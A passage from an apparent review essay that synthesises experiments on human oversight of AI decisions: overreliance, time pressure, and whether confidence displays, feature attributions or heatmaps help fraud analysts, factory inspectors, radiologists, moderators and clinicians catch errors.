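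A fraud decision has only two possible answers, so much of this benefit disappears. An analyst restricted to the set would have a choice only when it contained both answers, so the stricter design amounts to a review band. It would also prevent her from overriding the system, an ability that Article 14 of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

### What pooled results show

The largest meta-analysis, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.39. Combinations tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the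 AI was better. Neither explanations nor confidence displays significantly changed these results.

That finding comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways, so it is weaker evidence about explanations than a randomised comparison within one experiment. A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues compared the three groups more directly. People given the AI's predictions and explanations did better than people working alone, but not measurably better than people given only the predictions. Both analyses measured performance on the whole task, so they could show no benefit from an aid that helped people catch more errors but also led them to reject more correct outputs.

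*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 more recent experiments, all of which measured whether people relied on AI at the right times. The displays and procedures tested improved reliance in seven experiments, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. This count weights small and large experiments equally and does not estimate the size of any benefit. But it suggests that the near-zero average effect may combine designs that help with designs that harm, and a bank would have to test its own screen to learn whether it helps or harms.

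In 20 of the 22 experiments, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. This lets researchers see what the AI changed, but Buçinca and colleagues tested the same step as a remedy for overreliance, so many of the experiments may show people being more careful than usual. A fraud analyst who sees the score and the reasons as soon as a case opens could be easier to mislead than the participants were.

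### Volunteers and frequent errors

The participants in 20 of those 22 experiments were novices, and seven of the experiments used a simulated AI. Novices are suitable for comparing two displays, because if researchers assign people to the displays at random, any difference in results must come from the display or from chance. But the rate at which novices accept wrong outputs is a poor estimate of the rate for trained analysts.

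These experiments could understate or overstate how well analysts catch errors. Participants who earn a few cents per answer have little reason to check, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher pay reduced overreliance, so people with more at stake may catch more errors. Analysts may also have information that the model lacks, while participants in the income and multiple-choice experiments mostly did not. But participants finish in half an hour, while analysts see similar cases every day and may stop looking closely at a system that is nearly always right.

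Errors are far more common in these experiments than in most working systems. The AI was wrong in at least 16% of the cases in the main experiments described here, and on about half of the multiple-choice questions that Steyvers and colleagues used. Frequent errors let researchers study how people respond to wrong suggestions with fewer participants. In the meal experiment, 100 people who each judged 24 meals would see 600 wrong suggestions. If only 1% of suggestions were wrong, it would take 2,500 people to see as many.

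People who see frequent errors also learn to expect them. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave participants practice with an AI that made mistakes, and Bansal and colleagues showed theirs the right answer after every case. A bank's analyst rarely gets such prompt feedback. An explanation that helps someone who has just seen the AI fail twice in ten cases may not help her when only one output in a hundred is wrong.

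## Experiments in which time was short or measured

Researchers set a time limit for each case, reward people for speed, or let people work at their own pace and record how long they take. A fixed limit gives the clearest evidence about the effect of time. If researchers randomly assign each case 10 or 25 seconds, any systematic difference in the answers must come from the extra time. A reward for speed shows how people trade accuracy for speed when they divide up their own time, as an analyst with a long queue has to. Recorded times show how long people look at an aid when nobody hurries them, but they are poor evidence of how time affects the answers, because people spend longer on cases they find hard.

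### How long people look at an attribution

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the work of 283 online participants who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant judged 15 students twice, first from a table of grades, fees and family background, and again after seeing an AI's suggestion. The suggestion was right for 11 of the 15 students. One group saw only the suggestion. The others also saw how much each item in the table had contributed to it, shown as coloured highlights on the table, a bar chart or written text.

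The middle column below shows how much longer people took to make the final decision with an explanation than without one. The last column applies these ratios to an imaginary analyst who needs three seconds to act on a suggestion without an explanation.

| Format of the attribution | Time compared with no explanation | Analyst's time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 1.9 times | about 6 seconds |
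| Bar chart | 3.2 times | about 9.5 seconds |
| Text | 4.0 times | 12 seconds |

If this analyst had five seconds per case, all three formats would take too long. The ratios are approximate because the highlights were tested in a first round with a simulated AI, and the chart and text in a second round with a working model. Spillner and colleagues think much of the difference comes from the formats' length and complexity.

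Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases, and they took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first answer. In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation. Of those who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. The researchers first concluded that almost nobody had taken the task seriously, but later decided they had hidden the instruction too well. It came with the easiest case, where the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer, so participants had little reason to read on. The check still suggests that most people did not read every explanation closely.

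Final answers were right 75.1% of the time when people took under two seconds and 66.8% when they took over 20, probably in part because the slow cases were harder. Participants scored 72.3% overall, and accepting every suggestion unread would have scored 73%, so overall accuracy can't show whether anyone was checking the AI.

When the AI contradicted their first answer, participants switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. The text explanation took longest to read and was the most persuasive. Among its readers, those with no experience of AI switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the explanation barely helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones. Those with some experience were more selective, at 51.1% and 36.9%.

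Spending longer on a decision does not guarantee better oversight. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures, with AI advice but no explanations. One group believed the disease was life-threatening and that mistakes could cost them a bonus of £4.50. The other believed the disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50. The high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis, yet accepted more wrong advice and was no more accurate overall.

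In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer that the AI contradicted. Johnson writes that under high stakes people deferred more to wrong advice as they took longer, but the paper's estimates imply only that the benefit of taking longer disappeared. The result is also somewhat at odds with the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which higher pay reduced overreliance. A path through a maze is easy to check, whereas Johnson's participants could check the AI's answer only against their own uncertain judgement.

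### What a time limit does to reliance

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, varied the time directly. They trained 47 online workers to predict whether a school student would pass a course, and told them that the AI was 85% accurate. The workers judged 36 students with the AI's prediction on screen, in blocks that allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. The researchers reversed the AI's correct predictions for eight students who were moderately difficult to judge, so that the workers had a fair chance of noticing the error.

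Participants rejected 48% of these false predictions with 10 seconds and 67% with 25 seconds, so overreliance fell from 52% to 33%. On the other cases they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time at both limits, which suggests that the extra time did not simply make them more likely to disagree in general. The estimated effect of the 15 extra seconds is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 27 percentage points, because each participant saw only two false predictions at each limit.

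Professionals also relied more on AI under a time limit, though the change was smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology professionals estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. For half the images in each round, a ten-second countdown ran on screen and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds, though participants could still answer afterwards.

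*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) reports the same number of participants, with the same mix of ages and experience, and the same image sources and procedure. The two papers evidently analyse one experiment, so their results count once.

Reliance is the share of the distance towards the AI's advice that a person moved. If *I* is the first estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, then

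reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

A pathologist who raises an estimate from 20% to 30% after seeing the AI's estimate of 40% has moved halfway and scores 0.5. In the table, a verdict is whether the estimate is above or below 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
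| Reliance on the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right verdicts that became wrong after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The AI reduced the average error with and without the countdown. People relied on the AI significantly more under the countdown, but wrong advice did not lead them to change more correct verdicts than it did without the countdown. The errors in those cases were larger under the countdown, though 19 cases per condition are too few to be sure of the difference.

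The AI's effect on verdicts looks worse than its effect on average error. Across both conditions, participants changed their verdict to match the AI's 67 times, and 38 of those changes were from right to wrong. An aid can thus bring estimates closer to the truth on average and still worsen decisions that depend on whether an estimate crosses a threshold.

The reliance formula also has the weakness of ignoring direction. If the pathologist in the example had moved from 20% to 10%, away from the advice, she would still have scored 0.25. People who repeat a difficult estimate after two weeks rarely give the same number, and hurry may make their answers vary more, so some of the rise in measured reliance could be noise. In a second analysis that accounts for direction, however, the weight of the AI's estimate still rose under the countdown, from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the participant's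 own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

The screen showed example cells and optional markings of the cells the AI had detected, but no confidence estimates or feature attributions. The experiment therefore provides evidence about reliance on the AI under time pressure, but not about whether either aid would have reduced that reliance.

### More time for the doubtful cases

If extra time helps people reject wrong outputs, a designer could move time from cases where the system's confidence is high to cases where it is low. Rastogi and colleagues had in mind fraud teams that check invoices flagged from tens of thousands a day. They prove that the best policy is to give high-confidence cases the minimum time and divide the rest among low-confidence ones, provided that extra time never lowers accuracy on low-confidence cases and never raises it on high-confidence ones. For example, if an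 analyst has an average of five seconds per case and a fifth of her cases are low-confidence, spending two seconds on each high-confidence case leaves 17 seconds for each low-confidence one.

In a test of the policy, 479 people judged 40 students. This time they saw three facts about each student that the AI did not have, including weekly hours of study, so they had a chance to correct it. The AI alone was right 60% of the time.

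| Group | Seconds per case | Right, all cases | Right, when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, time allotted at random | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with "low" or "high" confidence on screen | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Reallocating the time did not raise overall accuracy, and it barely helped people catch the errors it was meant to catch unless they could see the AI's confidence. The group that saw the confidence label was significantly more accurate on those cases than the other three AI groups combined. But people who never saw the AI's prediction did much better on them than any group that did. That comparison is fair for the two groups with confidence-based timing, because they had the same 25 seconds for these cases as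 the people who saw no prediction.

The label may have worked partly by explaining the timing. Without it, participants agreed less often with the AI's confident predictions, perhaps because the long pauses on doubtful cases made the AI seem worse than it was. No group saw the label with equal time for every case, so the label alone might have worked as well as the label combined with varied timing. Adding a label would be simpler for a bank than controlling how long each case stays on an analyst's screen.

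The policy also gives the least time to cases where the AI is confident but wrong. In this experiment, more time might not have helped much with those cases, since people without the AI got only 29.8% of them right. An analyst with access to information the model lacks, such as a travel notice, could do better, but only if she has time to look for it.

### Advice before or after a first answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of timing the advice. In the main experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to treat as many imaginary aliens as possible, choosing medicines by applying a set of logical rules. Half saw two on-screen timers, one for the whole session and one that suggested a limit of 60 seconds per alien. The best performer in each group won a bonus.

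The AI recommended the best medicine in about 60% of cases, a weaker but acceptable one in 20%, and a wrong one in 20%. It gave a reason that participants could check against the rules. Some participants saw this advice at once. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, an approach that Buçinca and colleagues had tested as a remedy for overreliance. Participants scored 100% for choosing the best medicine and 50% for an acceptable one.

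| | Average score | Seconds per case | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no timers | 66% | 86 | – |
| No AI, timers | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice first, no timers | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Advice first, timers | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Advice after own answer, no timers | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Advice after own answer, timers | 76% | 55 | 44% |

The timers lowered the scores of people without AI by 15 points, but those of people with AI by only three. Despite this small drop, overreliance rose from 41% to 59% when the advice came first. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster than people who answered before seeing it, and scored about the same. Swaroop and colleagues therefore consider showing the advice first the better compromise between accuracy and speed.

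Whether an overseer should answer before seeing the advice depends on what happens to the cases she does not reach. On these averages, a person under time pressure who sees the advice first gets through about 29 cases in 20 minutes, 12 of them with bad advice, and follows the bad advice in seven. A person who answers first gets through 22 cases, nine of them with bad advice, and follows it in four. Each rejects about five bad recommendations. If unreviewed cases wait, answering first lets fewer errors through. If they take effect automatically, as they do at machine speed, the overseer stops about the same number of errors either way.

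The better design may also differ from person to person. The researchers divided participants into a half that followed bad advice more often and a half that followed it less. People tended to stay in the same half throughout the session, though personality questionnaires only weakly predicted which half they were in. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the half that followed bad advice more often scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they answered before seeing it. The other half did about as well either way and were faster with the advice first. A bank could in principle use test cases to identify which analysts to slow down, but this analysis was exploratory and did not show that adapting the screen to the person improves results.

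An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 159 people, alternated periods with and without timers. After working under time pressure, people kept much of their speed when the timers were gone. Analysts used to a fast queue might likewise gain little from an occasional quiet hour.

Time pressure can also make people rely on an AI too little. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then had limited time to reconsider. Shortening the time to reconsider usually made people less likely to adopt the AI's advice. Together with the results of Rastogi and colleagues, this suggests that hurried people stay close to the first answer they have, whether it came from the AI or from themselves.

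### Advice that arrives too late

In an emergency, a decision-support system often receives information no sooner than the people it is meant to help. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested decision support with 35 medical professionals, nearly all of them physicians. The participants heard reports on 12 simulated patients, based on injured children a hospital had treated, and decided whether each needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each report lasted about a minute and a half, and the participants then had 30 seconds, timed by a clock, to answer.

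In some cases participants had no support. In others, a screen summarised the findings as they came up in the report and marked the abnormal ones. In the rest, the screen also showed a predicted risk and a recommendation after the report ended. The researchers made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

The summary alone did not significantly improve decisions. When people had both the summary and the recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times those without support, and people took no longer to decide. The difference between the two kinds of support was not significant, so the experiment does not establish that the recommendation caused the improvement.

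The timing of the answers is another reason for caution. In 134 of the 408 decisions that should have come with a recommendation, the participant answered and moved on before it appeared. Correct recommendations led people to replace a wrong answer with a right one only 15 times. Answers that participants settled on during the report were right 64% of the time when a recommendation was due and 55% of the time with the summary alone, although the two screens were identical at that stage. The 64% is a little high because it excludes early mistakes that people corrected after the recommendation, but chance or the mix of cases may also have contributed to the difference.

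Mastrianni and colleagues describe a dilemma for designers. A recommendation based on the first few findings is more likely to be wrong, but one based on all of them may come after the team has committed to a course of action. Confidence estimates involve the same trade-off, since a system's confidence should usually be lower halfway through the report than at the end.

### Drivers and air traffic controllers

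A driver who has to take over from an automated car may have only seconds to do so. Some displays show such drivers the car's uncertainty as a percentage, bar or gauge. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) summarises earlier research on these displays, though its own experiment concerns pedestrians. In the earlier research, the displays could increase a driver's mental workload and slow the interaction, and drivers in interviews disagreed sharply about whether they wanted them. Low displayed confidence reduced drivers' trust in the car. Lower trust is useful if it makes the driver watch the road before anything goes wrong, but it is not evidence that the driver will brake or steer in time.

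*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports sessions in which controllers watched AI agents direct simulated traffic and commented aloud. The screen showed which aircraft an agent had treated as relevant to its decision, a display similar in purpose to a feature attribution. In one case, the agent treated it as a risk that a faster aircraft would catch up with a slower one. A controller pointed out that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and could see that the agent was too cautious.

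This is good evidence that experts can diagnose a fault from a short list of causes in terms they already use. However, the controllers commented on the agents' work and did not have to correct it under time pressure. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a display that lets controllers replay an agent's decisions step by step, but its designers intend it for review after a scenario has ended. None of this work measures whether a driver or controller with seconds to act corrects more errors with a display than without one.

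### The lower limit

The shortest time limit in these experiments was ten seconds, twice what some factory inspectors have for each item. In the pathology study, Rosbach and colleagues first calculated that participants needed about seven seconds just to think of an estimate and enter it. Pilot participants found that too short, so the researchers allowed ten. Pressing a single "release" button takes less time than typing a percentage. Many participants in the study by Spillner and colleagues made a final decision in under two seconds, but they had already studied the case and often only had to confirm their first answer.

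For a display to help someone stop a decision before it takes effect, the system must hold the decision for at least

time to compute the aid + time to read it + time to act

Suppose a bank holds a payment for ten seconds. If a LIME explanation takes four and a half seconds to compute, as it did on the server that Psychoula and colleagues used, the analyst has five and a half seconds left to read it and respond. With a confidence estimate, she has nearly all ten seconds, because the model produces the estimate along with the decision.

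If a bank's system decides on a payment within milliseconds, a human reviewer has no time to stop it. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second just to press a key when a light comes on. With less time than that, neither a shorter list of features nor a clearer chart can help. The reviewer could step in only if the decision were delayed, which is possible for some payments but not for emergency braking.

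## Trials with professionals on their own kind of work

A factory inspector may spend only five seconds on each product, barely enough time to read an aid and respond to it. The strongest evidence that an explanation can help at this pace comes from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, had 48 employees inspect photographs of circuit boards in a task that closely copied the factory's own. They then ran a similar trial with radiologists, and the two trials gave conflicting results on whether heatmaps help professionals catch an AI's mistakes.

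### Circuit boards at Siemens

Each employee judged the same 200 photographs of boards, for a total of 9,600 judgements. Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a missing or wrongly fitted component. The employees had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board. Everyone saw a reference photograph of a faultless board and a quality score from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. Twenty-six randomly chosen employees also saw a heatmap that marked where the board looked unlike faultless ones.

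The main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faultless boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. A worker who approved every board would be right 86% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| | Score alone | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Right outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
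| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Typical time per board | 5.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds |

The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI, while 19 of the 26 who also saw the heatmap did better.

Workers with the heatmap accepted fewer of the AI's wrong outputs, but most of their improvement came from overruling fewer right ones. The AI was wrong on only five of the 200 boards. The 22 workers with the score alone saw 110 wrong outputs between them and accepted 15, while the 26 with the heatmap saw 130 and accepted four. On average, a worker with the score alone overruled about 13 right outputs, compared with about three for a worker with the heatmap. The heatmap thus prevented about ten mistaken rejections per worker, but only about one mistaken acceptance for every two workers.

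An error rate of 2.5% is much closer to that of a working system than the rates in most volunteer experiments. But the evidence on catching errors therefore comes from only five photographs, and workers might respond differently to other errors. Defects were more common than these workers normally see, though this was true for both groups.

The heatmap did not slow the workers down and may have saved some of them time. Five of the 28 workers assigned to the score alone ran out of time, compared with one of the 28 assigned to the heatmap. Senoner and colleagues left these six out of the main analysis. When they included everyone they had excluded, the heatmap's advantage in balanced accuracy was about the same, at 8.1 points.

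This heatmap was also closely tied to how the score was calculated. The score measured how similar a photograph was to photographs of faultless boards, and the heatmap showed where it differed. A small defect may barely lower the score but still appear as a bright patch, which could help a worker catch it when the score is still high.

People without factory experience benefited nearly as much. In a third experiment, 430 online workers inspected the same boards. Their balanced accuracy was 72.4% without AI, 81.4% with the score and 87.6% with the score and heatmap. The heatmap raised the share of wrong outputs they overruled from 65.8% to 79.1%, again without taking extra time. The larger sample makes the finding on overreliance more convincing, although the experiment used the same five errors. The heatmap's benefit also seems not to have depended much on expertise, since anyone can compare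 a marked spot with a reference photograph.

### Lung lesions on chest X-rays

In the radiology trial, 113 US radiologists each examined 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lung lesion. All the radiologists saw scores from an AI that was wrong on five of the images. About half also saw heatmaps from GradCAM, a gradient-based attribution method for image networks, showing which regions contributed most to the AI's predictions.

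| | Score alone | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| X-rays with lesions identified | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right outputs followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Typical time per X-ray | 10.7 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

Balanced accuracy rose because radiologists with the heatmap raised fewer false alarms, not because they found more lesions. The published averages imply that they wrongly reported a lesion on 23% of the clear X-rays, down from 32%. Both groups found far more lesions than the AI, which identified only five of the seven X-rays with lesions, so the radiologists' own judgement still helped with detection.

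Radiologists who saw the heatmap agreed with the AI more often than those who saw only the score, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They accepted an average of 2.5 of the five wrong outputs, compared with 2.1 in the score-only group. The difference is small and could be due to chance or to the particular five images.

### Two trials with the same fraud analysts

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues tested lists of features with three professional fraud analysts. They used real payments from an online merchant, all with model scores in the range sent for human review. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then also the model's score, and finally also a list of the six features that had contributed most to the score. The lists came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, which follows a case through each decision tree and assigns each change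 in the score to the feature tested at that point.

| What the analysts saw | Decisions right | Frauds caught | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |

The analysts were most accurate with neither the score nor the explanations. Showing them the score alone lowered their accuracy, and adding explanations appears to have recovered much of that loss, but none of the gains over the score alone was statistically significant.

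The researchers had also selected the payments so that half were fraudulent, whereas about 15% of payments in the review band actually were. The analysts apparently kept expecting much less fraud than the sample contained. With the score on screen, they approved about 78% of the payments. Approving all of them would have been correct half the time.

LIME's lists also varied little between payments. Together they used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in 90% of the lists. An analyst who sees the same reason for nearly every payment learns little from it about any particular one.

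#### The repeat with real fraud rates

Jesus and several of the same colleagues then ran a second trial with Amarasinghe and colleagues at the same merchant. The same three analysts reviewed 500 payments they had not seen before with each version of the screen, with fraud occurring at its true rate. This time they could also escalate payments, as in their normal work.

The new trial also measured errors in money. The main measure was the revenue lost to wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

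revenue lost = (3 × value of approved frauds + 0.8 × value of blocked genuine payments) / (4 × value of all genuine payments)

The 4 in the denominator counts the payment itself and an estimated three times its value in future business. This measure can favor less accurate decisions. If all payments had the same value, approving every one would be right 85% of the time but lose 13.2% of the possible revenue. With the score on screen, the analysts were right 82.2% of the time but lost 8.9% of the possible revenue.

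Two other versions of the screen served as placebos. One listed features picked at random from those the model used. The other listed irrelevant details, such as the number of cents in the amount or the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Frauds caught | Escalated | Mean seconds | Mean seconds without the escalation charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 9.5% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 | 43.8 |
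| Data and score | 8.9% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 | 38.1 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 | 48.1 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 | 48.8 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 | 42.1 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 | 49.1 |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 | 52.6 |

None of the three real methods significantly changed the revenue lost or the share of frauds caught, compared with the score alone. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations on revenue. The trial had only about 75 frauds for each version, so it could have missed a moderate effect, but the share of frauds caught was lower with every list than with the score alone.

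The analysts were more confident with the real explanations. They gave their decisions the highest confidence rating 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. Yet the loss of revenue was largest with LIME. With the placebos, the analysts were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the information much lower. They could tell a sensible list from a senseless one, but this did not improve their decisions.

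#### What the lists cost in time

Adding SHAP raised the mean time per payment by 16 seconds. In the earlier example, 14,700 of this merchant's payments fall in the review band each day. At that volume, the extra time comes to about 65 hours a day, or full shifts for eight analysts.

Some of that time is senior analysts' time, because the means include 600 seconds for each escalated payment. Escalation adds 13.2 seconds to the mean for the score alone, where 2.2% of payments were escalated, and 19.2 seconds to the mean for SHAP, where 3.2% were. The difference accounts for six of the 16 extra seconds, and the analysts' own work accounts for the other ten. Over 14,700 payments, that is about 41 extra hours for the analysts and 24 for their senior colleagues. The difference in escalation rates was not statistically significant, so the 41-hour estimate is more dependable than the 24-hour one.

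Removing the charge also reduces the score's time advantage over the data alone. The score appeared to save 28 seconds per payment, but 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations, and the analysts themselves became only about six seconds faster.

Practice or tiredness could account for some of these differences, because the analysts worked first with the data, then with the score, and then with each kind of list, starting with SHAP and ending with the placebos. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore the lists by the time the placebos appeared, since the analysts were slower with SHAP than with random features. But without the escalation charge, the analysts took almost the same time with both, so the decision times do not support that suggestion.

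Three people are also too few to represent fraud analysts in general, although they were all the analysts available for this work. One reported working faster after she or he stopped using explanations that made no sense, while another carefully double-checked them. A larger group might have contained more of one type than the other. The analysts also received no feedback on their decisions during the trial. In their normal work they periodically learn which cases they got wrong, so with feedback they might have learned to use the lists better over time.

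### Hateful posts at Snapchat

Explanations can also save time. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 professional moderators from Snapchat to decide whether posts broke the rules on hate speech. Each moderator judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with a general description of the rule supposedly broken, and 800 with the relevant words marked and labelled, for example as naming the target group or comparing it to something less than human. The order of the three versions varied between moderators.

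The general description had no measurable effect on speed. Marking the words reduced the average time per post by 7.4%, from 18.14 seconds to 16.80, without a significant change in accuracy. Over eight hours of uninterrupted work, that would let a moderator judge about 1,710 posts instead of 1,590.

In a survey afterwards, 12% of the moderators said they had ignored the general descriptions and 80% said they had looked at them only when in doubt. 60% said they had used the marked words consistently. The benefit varied among the 25 moderators. Nine became significantly faster and three became slower. All three had seen the marked words in their first batch, when they were still getting used to posts unlike those they normally moderate.

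The trial is weaker evidence about model-generated explanations, because these came from human annotators. The researchers deliberately added some errors. In each version, 10% of the posts broke no rule, and another 10% were hateful but came with a wrong explanation when one was shown. Calabrese and colleagues used human annotations because the best published model for this task scored only 53% on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and wrong markings. The trial therefore shows how well-made markings can affect a moderator's speed, but a system that often marked the wrong words might save no time.

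The moderators' accuracy did not change significantly, even on posts with wrong explanations. Some said they still had to read the whole post for context. This may have kept the explanations from misleading them, but it also limits how much time markings can save.

### A heart-sound system that stopped working

An overseer may also have to notice that a system has become unreliable, which is harder than correcting a single output. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. The participants classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI, and could replay each recording as often as they liked.

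They saw the AI's verdict and two visual displays of the sound, but no confidence estimate for the individual verdict and no feature attribution. According to the instructions, the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers controlled the AI's verdicts so that they were correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and none of the last ten. In those last ten, the displays also came from different recordings than the sound, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

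Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. The system's verdicts on the last ten were all wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants had accepted 42% of those verdicts.

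Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, one of the remedies for overreliance that Buçinca and colleagues tested. It did not help, and on the last ten recordings this group accepted 48% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 35% in the group that saw the verdict first. Their own answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so they did not find the later recordings harder to judge. But they became less confident in those answers, even before seeing the AI's verdict. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system.

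A real malfunction might be subtler, and doctors usually have more information about a patient than a heart sound. Schlicker and colleagues propose uncertainty indicators and explanations as possible remedies, but their trial tested neither. A confidence estimate would warn a doctor only if it fell when the system failed. The researchers also argue that hospitals and developers are better able than a hurried doctor to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor results across many patients.

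### Explanations that a person can check

Explanations helped most where they led people to something they could check quickly. At Siemens, a bright patch showed the worker where to look, and the reference photograph showed what should be there. She could approve the board if the patch covered a speck of dust and reject it if a component was missing. The marked words in a post let a moderator go straight to the likely violation. Both results fit Vasconcelos and colleagues' account that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking easier.

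A list of weighted features offers much less to check. A fraud analyst can confirm that a card has never been used in a country before, but that is also true of many honest travellers. The irrelevant details in the second fraud trial had the same weakness in an extreme form. The researchers chose details that analysts could verify in the payment data, such as the number of cents in the amount, but verifying them does not help determine whether a payment is fraudulent. An explanation therefore has to point to something that is quick to check and helps decide the case.

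The X-ray heatmap marks a spot, but Senoner and colleagues point out that healthy patients' X-rays can vary widely, so no reference image can show what a particular patient's lung should look like. The radiologist has to judge the marked spot from experience, and the AI may have drawn her attention away from a lesion elsewhere. This could explain why heatmaps helped people overrule wrong outputs at the factory but not in radiology.

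The trials differ in other ways that could also explain the results. The Siemens AI was so accurate that almost anything that made workers follow it more would have raised their scores, though its accuracy cannot explain why they also overruled more of its errors. The fraud analysts saw only payments from the review band, where the model was unsure, and explaining an uncertain score may not help much. No trial varied only how easily professionals could check an explanation. Siemens could test this by showing the heatmap to one group with the reference photograph and to another without it.

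Mixed results are common in medicine too. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that people did better with AI than alone in 76 of 87 studies, but that explanations and displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects.

The fraud analysts asked for explanations they could easily check against other parts of the data. They also wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been on past payments, and one suggested putting all the important information in one window to avoid scrolling. For the declined card payment, a bank could replace "new country, +0.38" with the card's recent locations and any travel notice on file.

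## What has been observed in systems in use

Observers of a working system usually don't know which outputs are wrong. They usually have no comparison group either, because nobody repeats a real decision with a different display. The public often never learns what the display showed, and most of the cases that become known ended badly. But observers do see people with real responsibilities, who work under orders or quotas and have formed habits over months.

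### Air defence, target lists and insurance claims

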